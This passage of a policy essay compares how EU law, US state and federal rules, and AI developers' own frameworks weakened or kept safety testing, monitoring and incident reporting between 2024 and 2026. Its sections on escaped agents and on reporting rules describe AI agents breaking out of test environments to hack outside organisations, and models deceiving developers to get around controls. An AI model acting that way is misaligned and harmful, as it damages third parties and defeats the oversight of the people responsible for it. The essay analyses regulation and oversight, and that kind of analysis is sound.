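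Somewhat larger companies now get some of the relief that the 2024 Act gave to small ones. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the limits as fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. These companies may use a simplified form for technical documentation and face lower maximum fines. According to the law, the level of protection stays the same. But a company with 700 employees could sell hiring software to thousands of employers, so its size is a poor guide to how many people a fault would affect.

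The amending law makes a small change to the rules on monitoring plans. The 2024 Act required the Commission to issue a binding common template by February 2026. The amending law removes the Commission's power to do so and instead requires it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk requirements apply. Companies must still have a monitoring plan and include it in their technical documentation.

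The European Union justified this change as letting companies fit monitoring to their own organisation. That is reasonable, since a hiring tool and a surgical robot fail in different ways, but a regulator reading 500 plans can find the companies that never check for bias much faster if the plans share a format. The EU kept a common format for one check done before a system is used. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that organisations assessing a system's effect on people's rights will have to use the Commission's template once it is final.

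| Change | Check affected | How the law weakened it |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk requirements start 12 to 16 months later | Mainly pre-approval checks | Postponed |
| More existing systems escape the requirements | Pre-approval checks and monitoring | Applied to fewer cases |
| Narrower "safety component" | Pre-approval checks and monitoring | Applied to fewer cases |
| Machinery moves to its own law | Pre-approval checks and monitoring | Postponed until the new rules apply |
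| Shorter entry for systems that companies exempt themselves | Reporting duty | Lower standard |
| Simpler documentation for more companies | Pre-approval checks | Lower standard |
| Common template for monitoring plans | Post-approval monitoring | Made voluntary |

On this list, pre-approval checks were weakened the most, but the law did not abolish any kind of check outright. Almost none of the high-risk duties had taken effect yet, so people in Europe lost protection they had been promised but did not yet have.

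### Did monitoring move too?

The amending law postpones only three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, those that define high-risk, set the technical requirements and assign duties to companies. It doesn't postpone the articles on monitoring and incident reports, which are in a later chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, an entry in a database of digital laws, therefore lists both duties as in force since 2 August 2026. For AI in products, it describes them as brought forward, because the original date was a year later.

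If that reading holds in practice, the EU delayed the checks required before sale but kept the monitoring duties, the opposite of what the neglected-work account predicts. But those duties seem to apply to almost nobody yet. Companies only have to monitor high-risk systems, and the article that defines them won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The monitoring is also mainly meant to check whether a system still meets requirements that haven't taken effect.

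The exemption for existing systems is another obstacle. As the amended Act is worded, none of the high-risk rules apply to a system sold before the new date unless its design changes significantly after that date. If the hiring software goes on sale in January 2027, the firm would not need a monitoring plan that year, and possibly not in 2030 either. The same applies to every high-risk system sold during the delay, except those intended for public authorities, which have the 2030 deadline.

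A court could still disagree, but for now assessment, monitoring and incident reporting seem to have been delayed together. The delay wasn't selective in practice, so it is weak evidence about which checks are cut first. The voluntary template is the only change aimed specifically at monitoring.

### The missing standards

The European Union justified the delay mainly by the lack of technical standards. The Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate and robust, for example, but leaves the details to European standards organisations. A company that follows their standards is presumed to comply with the law. Without them, the firm selling hiring software might spend a year on tests and then learn that the regulator expected different ones. Many countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that enforce the Act.

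Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, opposed a delay in September 2025, two months before the Commission proposed one. MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* reports that she stressed that standards had to be ready and national authorities in place. Neither was ready in time, so her change of position is understandable, but it also shows the weakness of a timetable that depends on standards. Companies help write them, and some would benefit if the work took longer. The fixed dates reduce the incentive to delay it.

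Missing standards are a good reason to postpone an assessment, but a much weaker reason to postpone incident reports. An employer doesn't need a European standard for accuracy to report that software rejected every applicant over 50. The EU could have applied the definition of high-risk on time, required incident reports, and postponed only the technical requirements. The reports might have helped the people writing the standards by showing which faults were common. But reports are of little use without an authority to read them, so national governments that were slow to set one up may have made this option harder too.

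### New bans and stronger inspectors

Parliament and the Council also added two bans that the Commission hadn't proposed. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems designed to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The bans also cover systems that predictably produce such material if their developers haven't taken adequate precautions. Those precautions must include correcting misuse that developers observe or others report, which creates a kind of monitoring duty. Cooley notes that systems already on the market get no exemption.

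The law gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act, much more to do. With some exceptions, the Office now supervises AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, such as a company's own chatbot. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Developers of high-risk systems in either group must send incident reports to the Office. The Office also takes charge of any outside assessment of these high-risk systems before sale, though it must delegate the testing to approved bodies.

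Its inspectors may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order access to an AI system. If a company refuses, the Office can fine it up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year, that is about €1.4 million a day. Until the high-risk requirements start, the inspectors will mostly enforce the bans and the rules on labelling AI-generated content. (Systems already on sale in August 2026 had four extra months to start marking such content.)

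Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes rules, in force since 10 August, on how the Commission appoints independent experts and how developers must give it technical access.

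The changes only loosely resemble the bargain in which companies accept closer supervision in return for lighter checks before sale, because the supervision and the lighter checks largely affect different companies. A firm that builds hiring software on someone else's model gets the delay, while the new inspectors mainly supervise the largest AI developers.

### Agents that escaped from tests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright.

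Two incidents that summer made these questions urgent. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). It asked, among other things, whether the companies ran their models in environments the models couldn't break out of.

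Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Officially, it was still assessing the companies' replies.

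The Act may not apply to these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes the lawyer Barry Scannell as saying that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity." He thinks the legislators never imagined agents escaping from tests, and calls it a stretch to treat an escape as putting a product into service.

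An unnamed Commission official agreed that the EU won't enforce the Act during testing but argued that it applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so the official considered that condition met. Stanciuc said the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Scannell's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "testing". The official's argument makes sense as policy, since a victim in Paris suffers the same damage whether or not the model was on sale. But it would let the Commission act only after an agent had done damage, and only if somebody noticed. If two companies tested dangerous agents behind equally weak barriers, and only one agent got out and attacked a European firm, the Commission could investigate the company whose agent escaped but would have no reason to look at the other. Members of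 the Act's scientific panel, which the Commission called to a special meeting about such incidents on 9 October, have warned that many may go unreported.

The 2024 Act already contained the research exemption, so the amending law didn't create this gap. If the lawyers are right, the EU never had a check on AI models during development that it could have cut.

Even after release, the AI Office depends heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter described by Uuk, several organisations, two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell urged the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about their computing power and test results. Checking such claims takes specialists, and before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández, a reporter for Agence Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter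 #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The amending law promises the Office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's ordinary budget negotiations.

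## What the United States dropped, kept and added

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. Its rules for the most powerful AI models come from a few states and from presidential orders, which a new president can revoke on the first day in office. Between 2023 and 2026, the federal government and the states moved in opposite directions. In January 2025 President Trump abolished a duty to report large training runs and safety tests, and in June 2026 he invited companies to let officials examine new models before release. California and New York dropped a proposed ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but kept duties to publish safety plans and report incidents.

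### The duty to report tests

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to tell the government which very large models they were training or planned to train and how they protected those models from theft. Companies also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to get a model to do something dangerous. The legal basis for these requirements was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence.

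The duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 10²³. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ calculations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take 1 million seconds (10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰), or about 12 days, to train a model large enough to report. Officials who knew where the clusters were could therefore ask about a model before it was finished.

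None of this required a company to get approval, or even wait for a reply, before releasing its model. Until official guidance on testing existed, the company had to report only the tests it had chosen to run.

The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey in 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting rule that September, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). It hadn't finished the rule by 20 January 2025, when Trump took office and revoked the 2023 order. He revoked 77 other orders and memoranda the same day, all listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which criticises diversity programmes and climate policy but gives no specific reason for ending the AI reporting duty. Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal the 2023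 order because he thought it hindered innovation.

The lobbying account doesn't explain this cut well, because the duty didn't delay releases, so companies had no time to gain from ending it. The neglected-work account doesn't explain it well either, because the president abolished the duty openly. The cut looks more like a new government undoing its predecessor's policies.

Voluntary pre-release testing continued after the federal reporting duty ended. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements didn't cover all leading developers or make the test results public. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, NIST's AI centre kept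 testing models before release, and many of the other leading developers later joined.

### California's two bills

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), went much further than the federal order. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer needed a written safety plan, protection against theft, and the ability to shut down the model and every copy the developer controlled.

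The developer couldn't release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable "critical harm". Examples included a cyberattack on infrastructure that killed many people or did $500 million of damage. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked every year that the developer was complying. But the developer didn't need a licence and judged the risk itself. The state's attorney general could sue if the developer broke the law.

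Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts for a better plan. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which is based on their report. In its analysis, the California State Assembly (2025) calls the law "much narrower than its predecessor" and says that it relies on transparency to make developers safe and accountable.

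California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and to tell the state's emergency services office about serious incidents (California Legislature, 2025). The law also protects employees who report dangers. It has applied since January 2026.

### The same change in New York

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which also banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amended text largely follows California's law.

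| Requirement | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release if the risk is unreasonable | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
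| New whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Both states dropped the condition on release and kept the reporting duties. The lobbying account predicts this, because only the condition could delay a product. But the condition was never in force in either state, so no working check was lost. New York also cut its maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. It added an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers.

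### What counts as an incident

California's reporting duty was weakened more than the table shows. Under SB 1047, a company would have had to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA's database of AI laws).

Suppose thieves copy a model in March and use it in November to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. Under the vetoed bill, the state would probably have heard about the theft within 72 hours. Under SB 53, the company doesn't have to report it until after the patient's death, and then has 15 days. A report in March could have led to a warning for hospitals, while a report after the death would mainly help investigators.

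The change also affects AI agents that escape from tests, as OpenAI's did when they hacked Hugging Face. SB 1047 treated a model acting on its own without a user's request as a reportable incident if this increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Companies must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe, but an escape that only damaged computers might not have to be reported. The states kept the reporting duty, but California applied it to fewer cases and gave companies more time to report.

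SB 53 requires more in other ways. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. This covers models that nobody outside the company can buy, which may fall under the EU's exemption for research and testing. Developers must also follow the safety frameworks they publish. If they change a framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

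The law's weakness is that each company writes its own framework. A firm that runs nine of the ten tests it promised breaks the law, even though it tests more than a firm that complies by promising two and running both. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The law's main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million, so one fine would be at most about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest of them.

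### Colorado and the attempts to override state laws

Colorado postponed its 2024 law on AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The law's scope is similar to the EU's list of high-risk uses. Employers and others who use such systems must assess the risk of discrimination, and developers must tell the attorney general about discrimination they discover. In August 2025 legislators moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 to give themselves another session to rewrite the law. They delayed the assessments and reports together, so the delay doesn't show which they valued more.

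Federal politicians have tried to remove state AI laws altogether. Congress considered a moratorium on them in 2025 but failed to pass one (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order that told his advisers to seek a law replacing state rules with a single national policy. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the final order limited what such a law should override, after even some Republicans in Congress had opposed an earlier draft.

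A president can't repeal a state law by order, so SB 53 stayed in force. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, notes that Trump's June 2026 order on AI neither overrides state laws nor creates a national reporting standard. If Congress overrode state laws without creating its own reporting duty, developers would have no general duty to report dangerous incidents to any American authority. A national law could give companies the single set of rules they reasonably want, instead of fifty, and still require incident reports.

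### Thirty days before the trusted partners

The June order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen the country's cybersecurity and keep its lead in AI. The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with several steps:

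1. The government develops a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government secrets, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids.
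4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the model's release to partners, not its release to the public. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, 2026) explains that customers may have to wait longer. The developer decides whether to take part, and the order says that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence.

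An earlier draft had given the government 90 days. Trump was due to sign it in front of technology executives, but the White House cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the cancellation reportedly followed phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders who opposed the draft. The most prominent public objection was that the draft would slow American companies in their race with China. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that industry representatives had also argued that 90 days would delay products. Twelve days later, Trump signed the 30-day version.

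Companies objected to the waiting period, and the government cut it by two-thirds before the check had begun. This is the clearest example in American AI policy of lobbying leading to weaker checks.

### What testers can do in a month

The order sets a maximum of thirty days and no minimum. A month, the time METR had at four companies, is enough to measure a model's hacking ability and look for ways past its safety rules.

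It leaves little time for repairs. Suppose the testers spend three days getting set up, two weeks testing, and three days documenting a serious fault. The developer then has ten days left. If the repair takes seven, the testers have three to check it, which is hardly enough to find out whether the repair created a new fault. They could ask for more time, but under a voluntary framework the developer can refuse.

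The number of testers matters as much as the number of days. If five companies each submitted six models a year for the full 30 days, the testers would have 900 days of model access a year, or an average of about two and a half models to test at any time. The Congressional Research Service warns that the order relies on existing funds and that the review may be too short to find some risks. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said the government had done "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work", according to PYMNTS.

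The classified test also covers only hacking. The 2023 order's questions to companies had covered biological weapons and models that could copy themselves. A model that was dangerous in those ways but mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify as a covered model under the 2026 order. NIST's centre can still test for other dangers under its own agreements, if the developer lets it.

The order doesn't require anything from the developer after release, such as incident reports, further tests or checks on later updates. The 2024 agreements with NIST had at least allowed access after release. The order does create a clearinghouse where companies and officials share weaknesses that AI finds in software and coordinate repairs. That should help protect hospitals and banks, but it monitors their software, not the AI models.

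### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department acted on models already in use. It told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or to let any foreign person use them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented and notes that it covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched off its newest versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality.

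Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again worldwide the next day (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government seems to have acted on a report from Amazon about a way to bypass the model's safety rules, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The withdrawal didn't depend on a monitoring programme. McCubbins and Schwartz, writing about Congress, called oversight that relies on outsiders to report problems a "fire alarm". It worked in this case because another large company knew whom to contact.

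The public learned little about the reasons. The government didn't publish its order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and weren't required to, S&P Global (2026) reports. When the controls ended, it wasn't clear what had changed, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether there was a serious danger or, if there was, whether Anthropic fixed it.

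### When a voluntary check becomes a licence

Two weeks after the Anthropic letter, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limit. On 8 July, 12 days later, the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for general release. Officials reportedly didn't complete the voluntary framework until early August.

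Adam Conner, a technology policy expert, describes these events in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He argues that the steps together amount to a licence, though no single step created one. A company may legally refuse to wait, but it has seen what happened to Anthropic.

OpenAI lost 12 days of full sales by waiting. If a company that refused to wait risked losing 18 days, as Anthropic did, then by a rough calculation waiting would be cheaper on average only if the chance of a withdrawal was above two in three (12 ÷ 18). But no company can know in advance how long a withdrawal will last, and most of the government's power comes from that uncertainty. If a company expected to lose 180 days, waiting would be cheaper even if the chance of a withdrawal was only 7 percent.

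Unlike an ordinary licence, this system offers developers and the public no published criteria, no deadline for the decision and no right of appeal. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) lists basic facts that the public still lacked, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it. He also asks whether companies that take part may share their models with foreign governments. The answer is particularly important to Britain's AI Security Institute, which depends on companies for early access.

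The government can reasonably keep the details of its hacking test secret, because developers could use them to train their models to do well or badly on it, and attackers could learn which weaknesses officials worry about. But this doesn't justify withholding the number of models tested, the average length of a review or the number of companies that refused. The government is less likely to publish these figures with the NSA leading than if NIST were in charge. For now, outsiders may learn more from the reports that California requires developers to publish.

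The White House denied that it was overseeing models, because government "overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to the law firm King & Spalding. Others supported the order because they hoped it would lead to something stricter. A contributor to Just Security regretted that the review wasn't binding, but called the classified test a sturdy foundation for reviewing new models, since a compulsory system would also need a way to measure when a model becomes dangerous.

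Critics disagree about whether the government is doing too much or too little. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. Transformer objects to the lack of formal tests and agreed thresholds, and calls the result the worst version of a licensing system. Both criticisms can be right, because an unpredictable check may heavily burden companies and still miss the dangerous models.

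People with very different politics fear that a president could misuse the power. Conner, whose think tank leans towards the Democrats, imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a model, or blocks a company while clearing a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The James Madison Institute, which opposes compulsory review, had warned that any such control point would become a political tool for whoever held office next, and preferred to rely on NIST's voluntary tests. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure and court review.

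Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Several senators had already written to ask for information about the framework. Under new leadership, committees could demand the document and question officials under oath without the president's consent, but a new law would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. In early December, the plans for a duty of care and for a legal power to block unsafe models were still proposals. Until one of them passes, the next president could revoke the June order as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's.

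## What AI developers cut when rivals release faster

An AI company can weaken most of its own safety checks without any change in the law. California makes the largest developers follow their published safety frameworks, but a company can still rewrite its framework. Much of the pressure to hurry comes from rivals that may soon release a better model. Since 2023, the leading companies have loosened their promises to hold back dangerous models, while at least one now publishes much more about the risks. Outsiders know less about how long companies test their models or how closely they monitor them after release.

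### The testing game

Suppose two companies have almost finished similar models. Each must decide whether to spend eight weeks or two weeks on safety tests, without knowing the other's choice. If both take eight weeks, each gains $300 million. If both take two weeks, each gains only $200 million, because neither gets ahead and both have more accidents to pay for. If only one hurries, it wins customers and gains $400 million, while the other gains $100 million.

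| What the rival does | Gain from testing for eight weeks | Gain from testing for two weeks | Gain from two weeks, after a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for eight weeks | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Tests for two weeks | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Without a penalty, a company gains 1 more by testing for only two weeks, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore hurry and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if neither hurried. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither company is reckless or thinks testing is useless.

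A penalty of 2 for short testing reverses the choice, since hurrying now leaves a company 1 worse off in either case. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if it were certain. If a regulator catches short tests with probability p, the expected penalty is 2p, which is greater than 1 only if the regulator catches more than half of them. At 40 percent, the expected penalty is 0.8, so a company again gains by hurrying. A penalty of 10 would work even if the regulator caught just over one short test in ten, but no penalty works if companies can keep the length of their tests secret.

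Real companies play this game every few months, which could help them keep testing. Suppose each company tests for eight weeks until the other hurries, then hurries in every later round. A company that hurries now gains 1 today and loses 1 in every later round. If it values each round at d times the one before, the later losses are worth d/(1 − d), which is at least 1 when d is at least one half. So two patient companies could keep testing properly without a penalty for hurrying. But each has to notice when the other hurries, and with five or six companies, a single impatient one is enough to make the rest hurry.

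Anthropic's chief executive thinks reputation can have a similar effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. In the game, careful testing wins if it brings recruits and customers worth more than 1. But recruits and customers can only reward testing they can see, and a developer may keep its good reputation after cutting the testing that earned it.

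Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and concedes that it works best for a leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. That is a bad trade if, as Mowshowitz believes, even the best safety practices are inadequate.

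### How long do companies test?

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Both the article and the models are now old, but developers still don't have to publish how many days they spend testing, even in the reports that California requires.

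The best evidence from 2026 is indirect. In February Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its models pass most of the quick and easy tests of biological knowledge. These tests fit a release schedule, but because the models pass them, the company can no longer use them to argue that a model poses little risk. Passing doesn't prove that the risk is high, either. Anthropic also supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

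Testing more often can also make each test worse. Under its 2023 safety framework, Anthropic had to repeat its tests every three months. In October 2024, it admitted that it had finished one round three days late and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. To avoid rushed work, it lengthened the interval to six months, halving the number of required rounds. The company said the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often rather than comprehensively. That is plausible, and the FDA's reviewers made a similar complaint about their deadlines.

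Weeks of testing are also an imperfect measure because automated tests may be faster. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that looks for ways past the company's safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic's target was for the system to do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to find such weaknesses. It compared the two on reward programmes that ran from April to September 2026, and judged in October that it had met the target three months early. If a machine can do in two days what hundreds of people did in months, a shorter test may be just as good. However, Anthropic assessed its own system, and the comparison covered only one kind of danger. Speed also helps less with problems that take time to appear, such as how a group of AI agents behaves over several weeks.

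A regulator that wanted a minimum testing period would need some way to measure it. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes one on the discussion forum LessWrong:

1. The developer computes a "hash" of the model, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, and files it with an auditor.
2. For a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, the developer may use that version only for safety tests.
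3. After that, its staff may use the version for other work.

Changing a model's weights changes its hash, so an auditor could check that the model in use is the same one the company held back, without taking a copy of it. In the game, this would make the length of the wait visible enough to punish, but it wouldn't show how much testing the company did during that time. A company could file the hash, assign two people to testing and have everyone else work on the next model.

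### Outside testers and published reports

Outside testers seem to have gained access since the 2025 reports, at least on paper. METR and Britain's AI Security Institute were already testing some models before release. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that outside groups could assess its models during training as well as just before launch. But it named no partner and set no terms of access, according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026).

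Anthropic went further in the same month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. The evaluators had started work by late November. Working in the building every week lets evaluators notice that a test has shrunk from eight weeks to two, which they couldn't tell from the finished model alone. Amodei gives this as the main reason for the arrangement, which he compares to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

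*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei saw it as support for steps like his own. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Because it carries no penalty, the accord leaves the payoffs in the game much as they were.

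Safety reports are different because a law now covers them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, arguing that the model wasn't advanced enough to need it. Since January 2026, California law has barred large developers from delaying the report until after launch, though a developer in a hurry can still write a thin one.

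Anthropic also publishes a broader assessment every three to six months. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* covers models the company has released and some it uses only internally. The report spends more than 60 pages on the danger that the models pursue goals of their own, including sections on what could be wrong with its argument. Even at that length, it could still leave things out. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points to Amodei's own admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

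### Does competition reach monitoring?

In the game, companies have less reason to cut monitoring than testing, because more testing delays a release and monitoring starts afterwards. But monitoring uses staff and computing power that could go into the next model, so companies face the same pressure to cut it that leaves regulators short of inspectors.

Anthropic was still monitoring its customers in 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) changed the company's rules in response to misuse it had observed over the previous year, including state media and government propaganda offices that used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. It is unclear whether Anthropic had more or fewer people monitoring for misuse than a year earlier.

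Safeguards may be weaker on the models that companies use internally. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that two researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, said that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Anthropic's August report describes automated checks on its internal use, so practice varies. Neither customers nor most regulators see internal use, so a company that skips safeguards there risks little until an agent escapes.

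### From a promise to pause to a promise to report

Companies have also rewritten their frameworks for handling dangerous models. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In the April 2025 version, it reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that overall risk wouldn't rise meaningfully. It also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covered.

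Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It loosened the rules in February 2025, writing that whether it adopted the protections might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. In September 2025, it expanded the framework by adding manipulation to its list of dangers and doing more to address models that might resist human control.

Making a promise conditional on rivals' behavior protects a company from the worst outcome in the game, where it gains 1 and its rival gains 4. But if all the companies make such promises, one careless developer can release the rest from theirs.

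Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was stricter at first. In 2023 the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic has revised the policy repeatedly since, reaching version 3.4 by December 2026.

| Version | Date | Main change | Effect on checks |
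|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three | Fewer tests, with more time for each |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | Lower standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Promise to pause dropped, regular risk reports added | Pre-release check weakened, reporting strengthened |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | A trust that helps govern the company may demand outside review of risk reports | Reporting strengthened |

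The timing of the May 2025 change looks bad because Anthropic first put that security standard into effect the same month. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model, and that the dangers the standard addressed came mostly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards.

Dropping the promise to pause was a much larger change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes it to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

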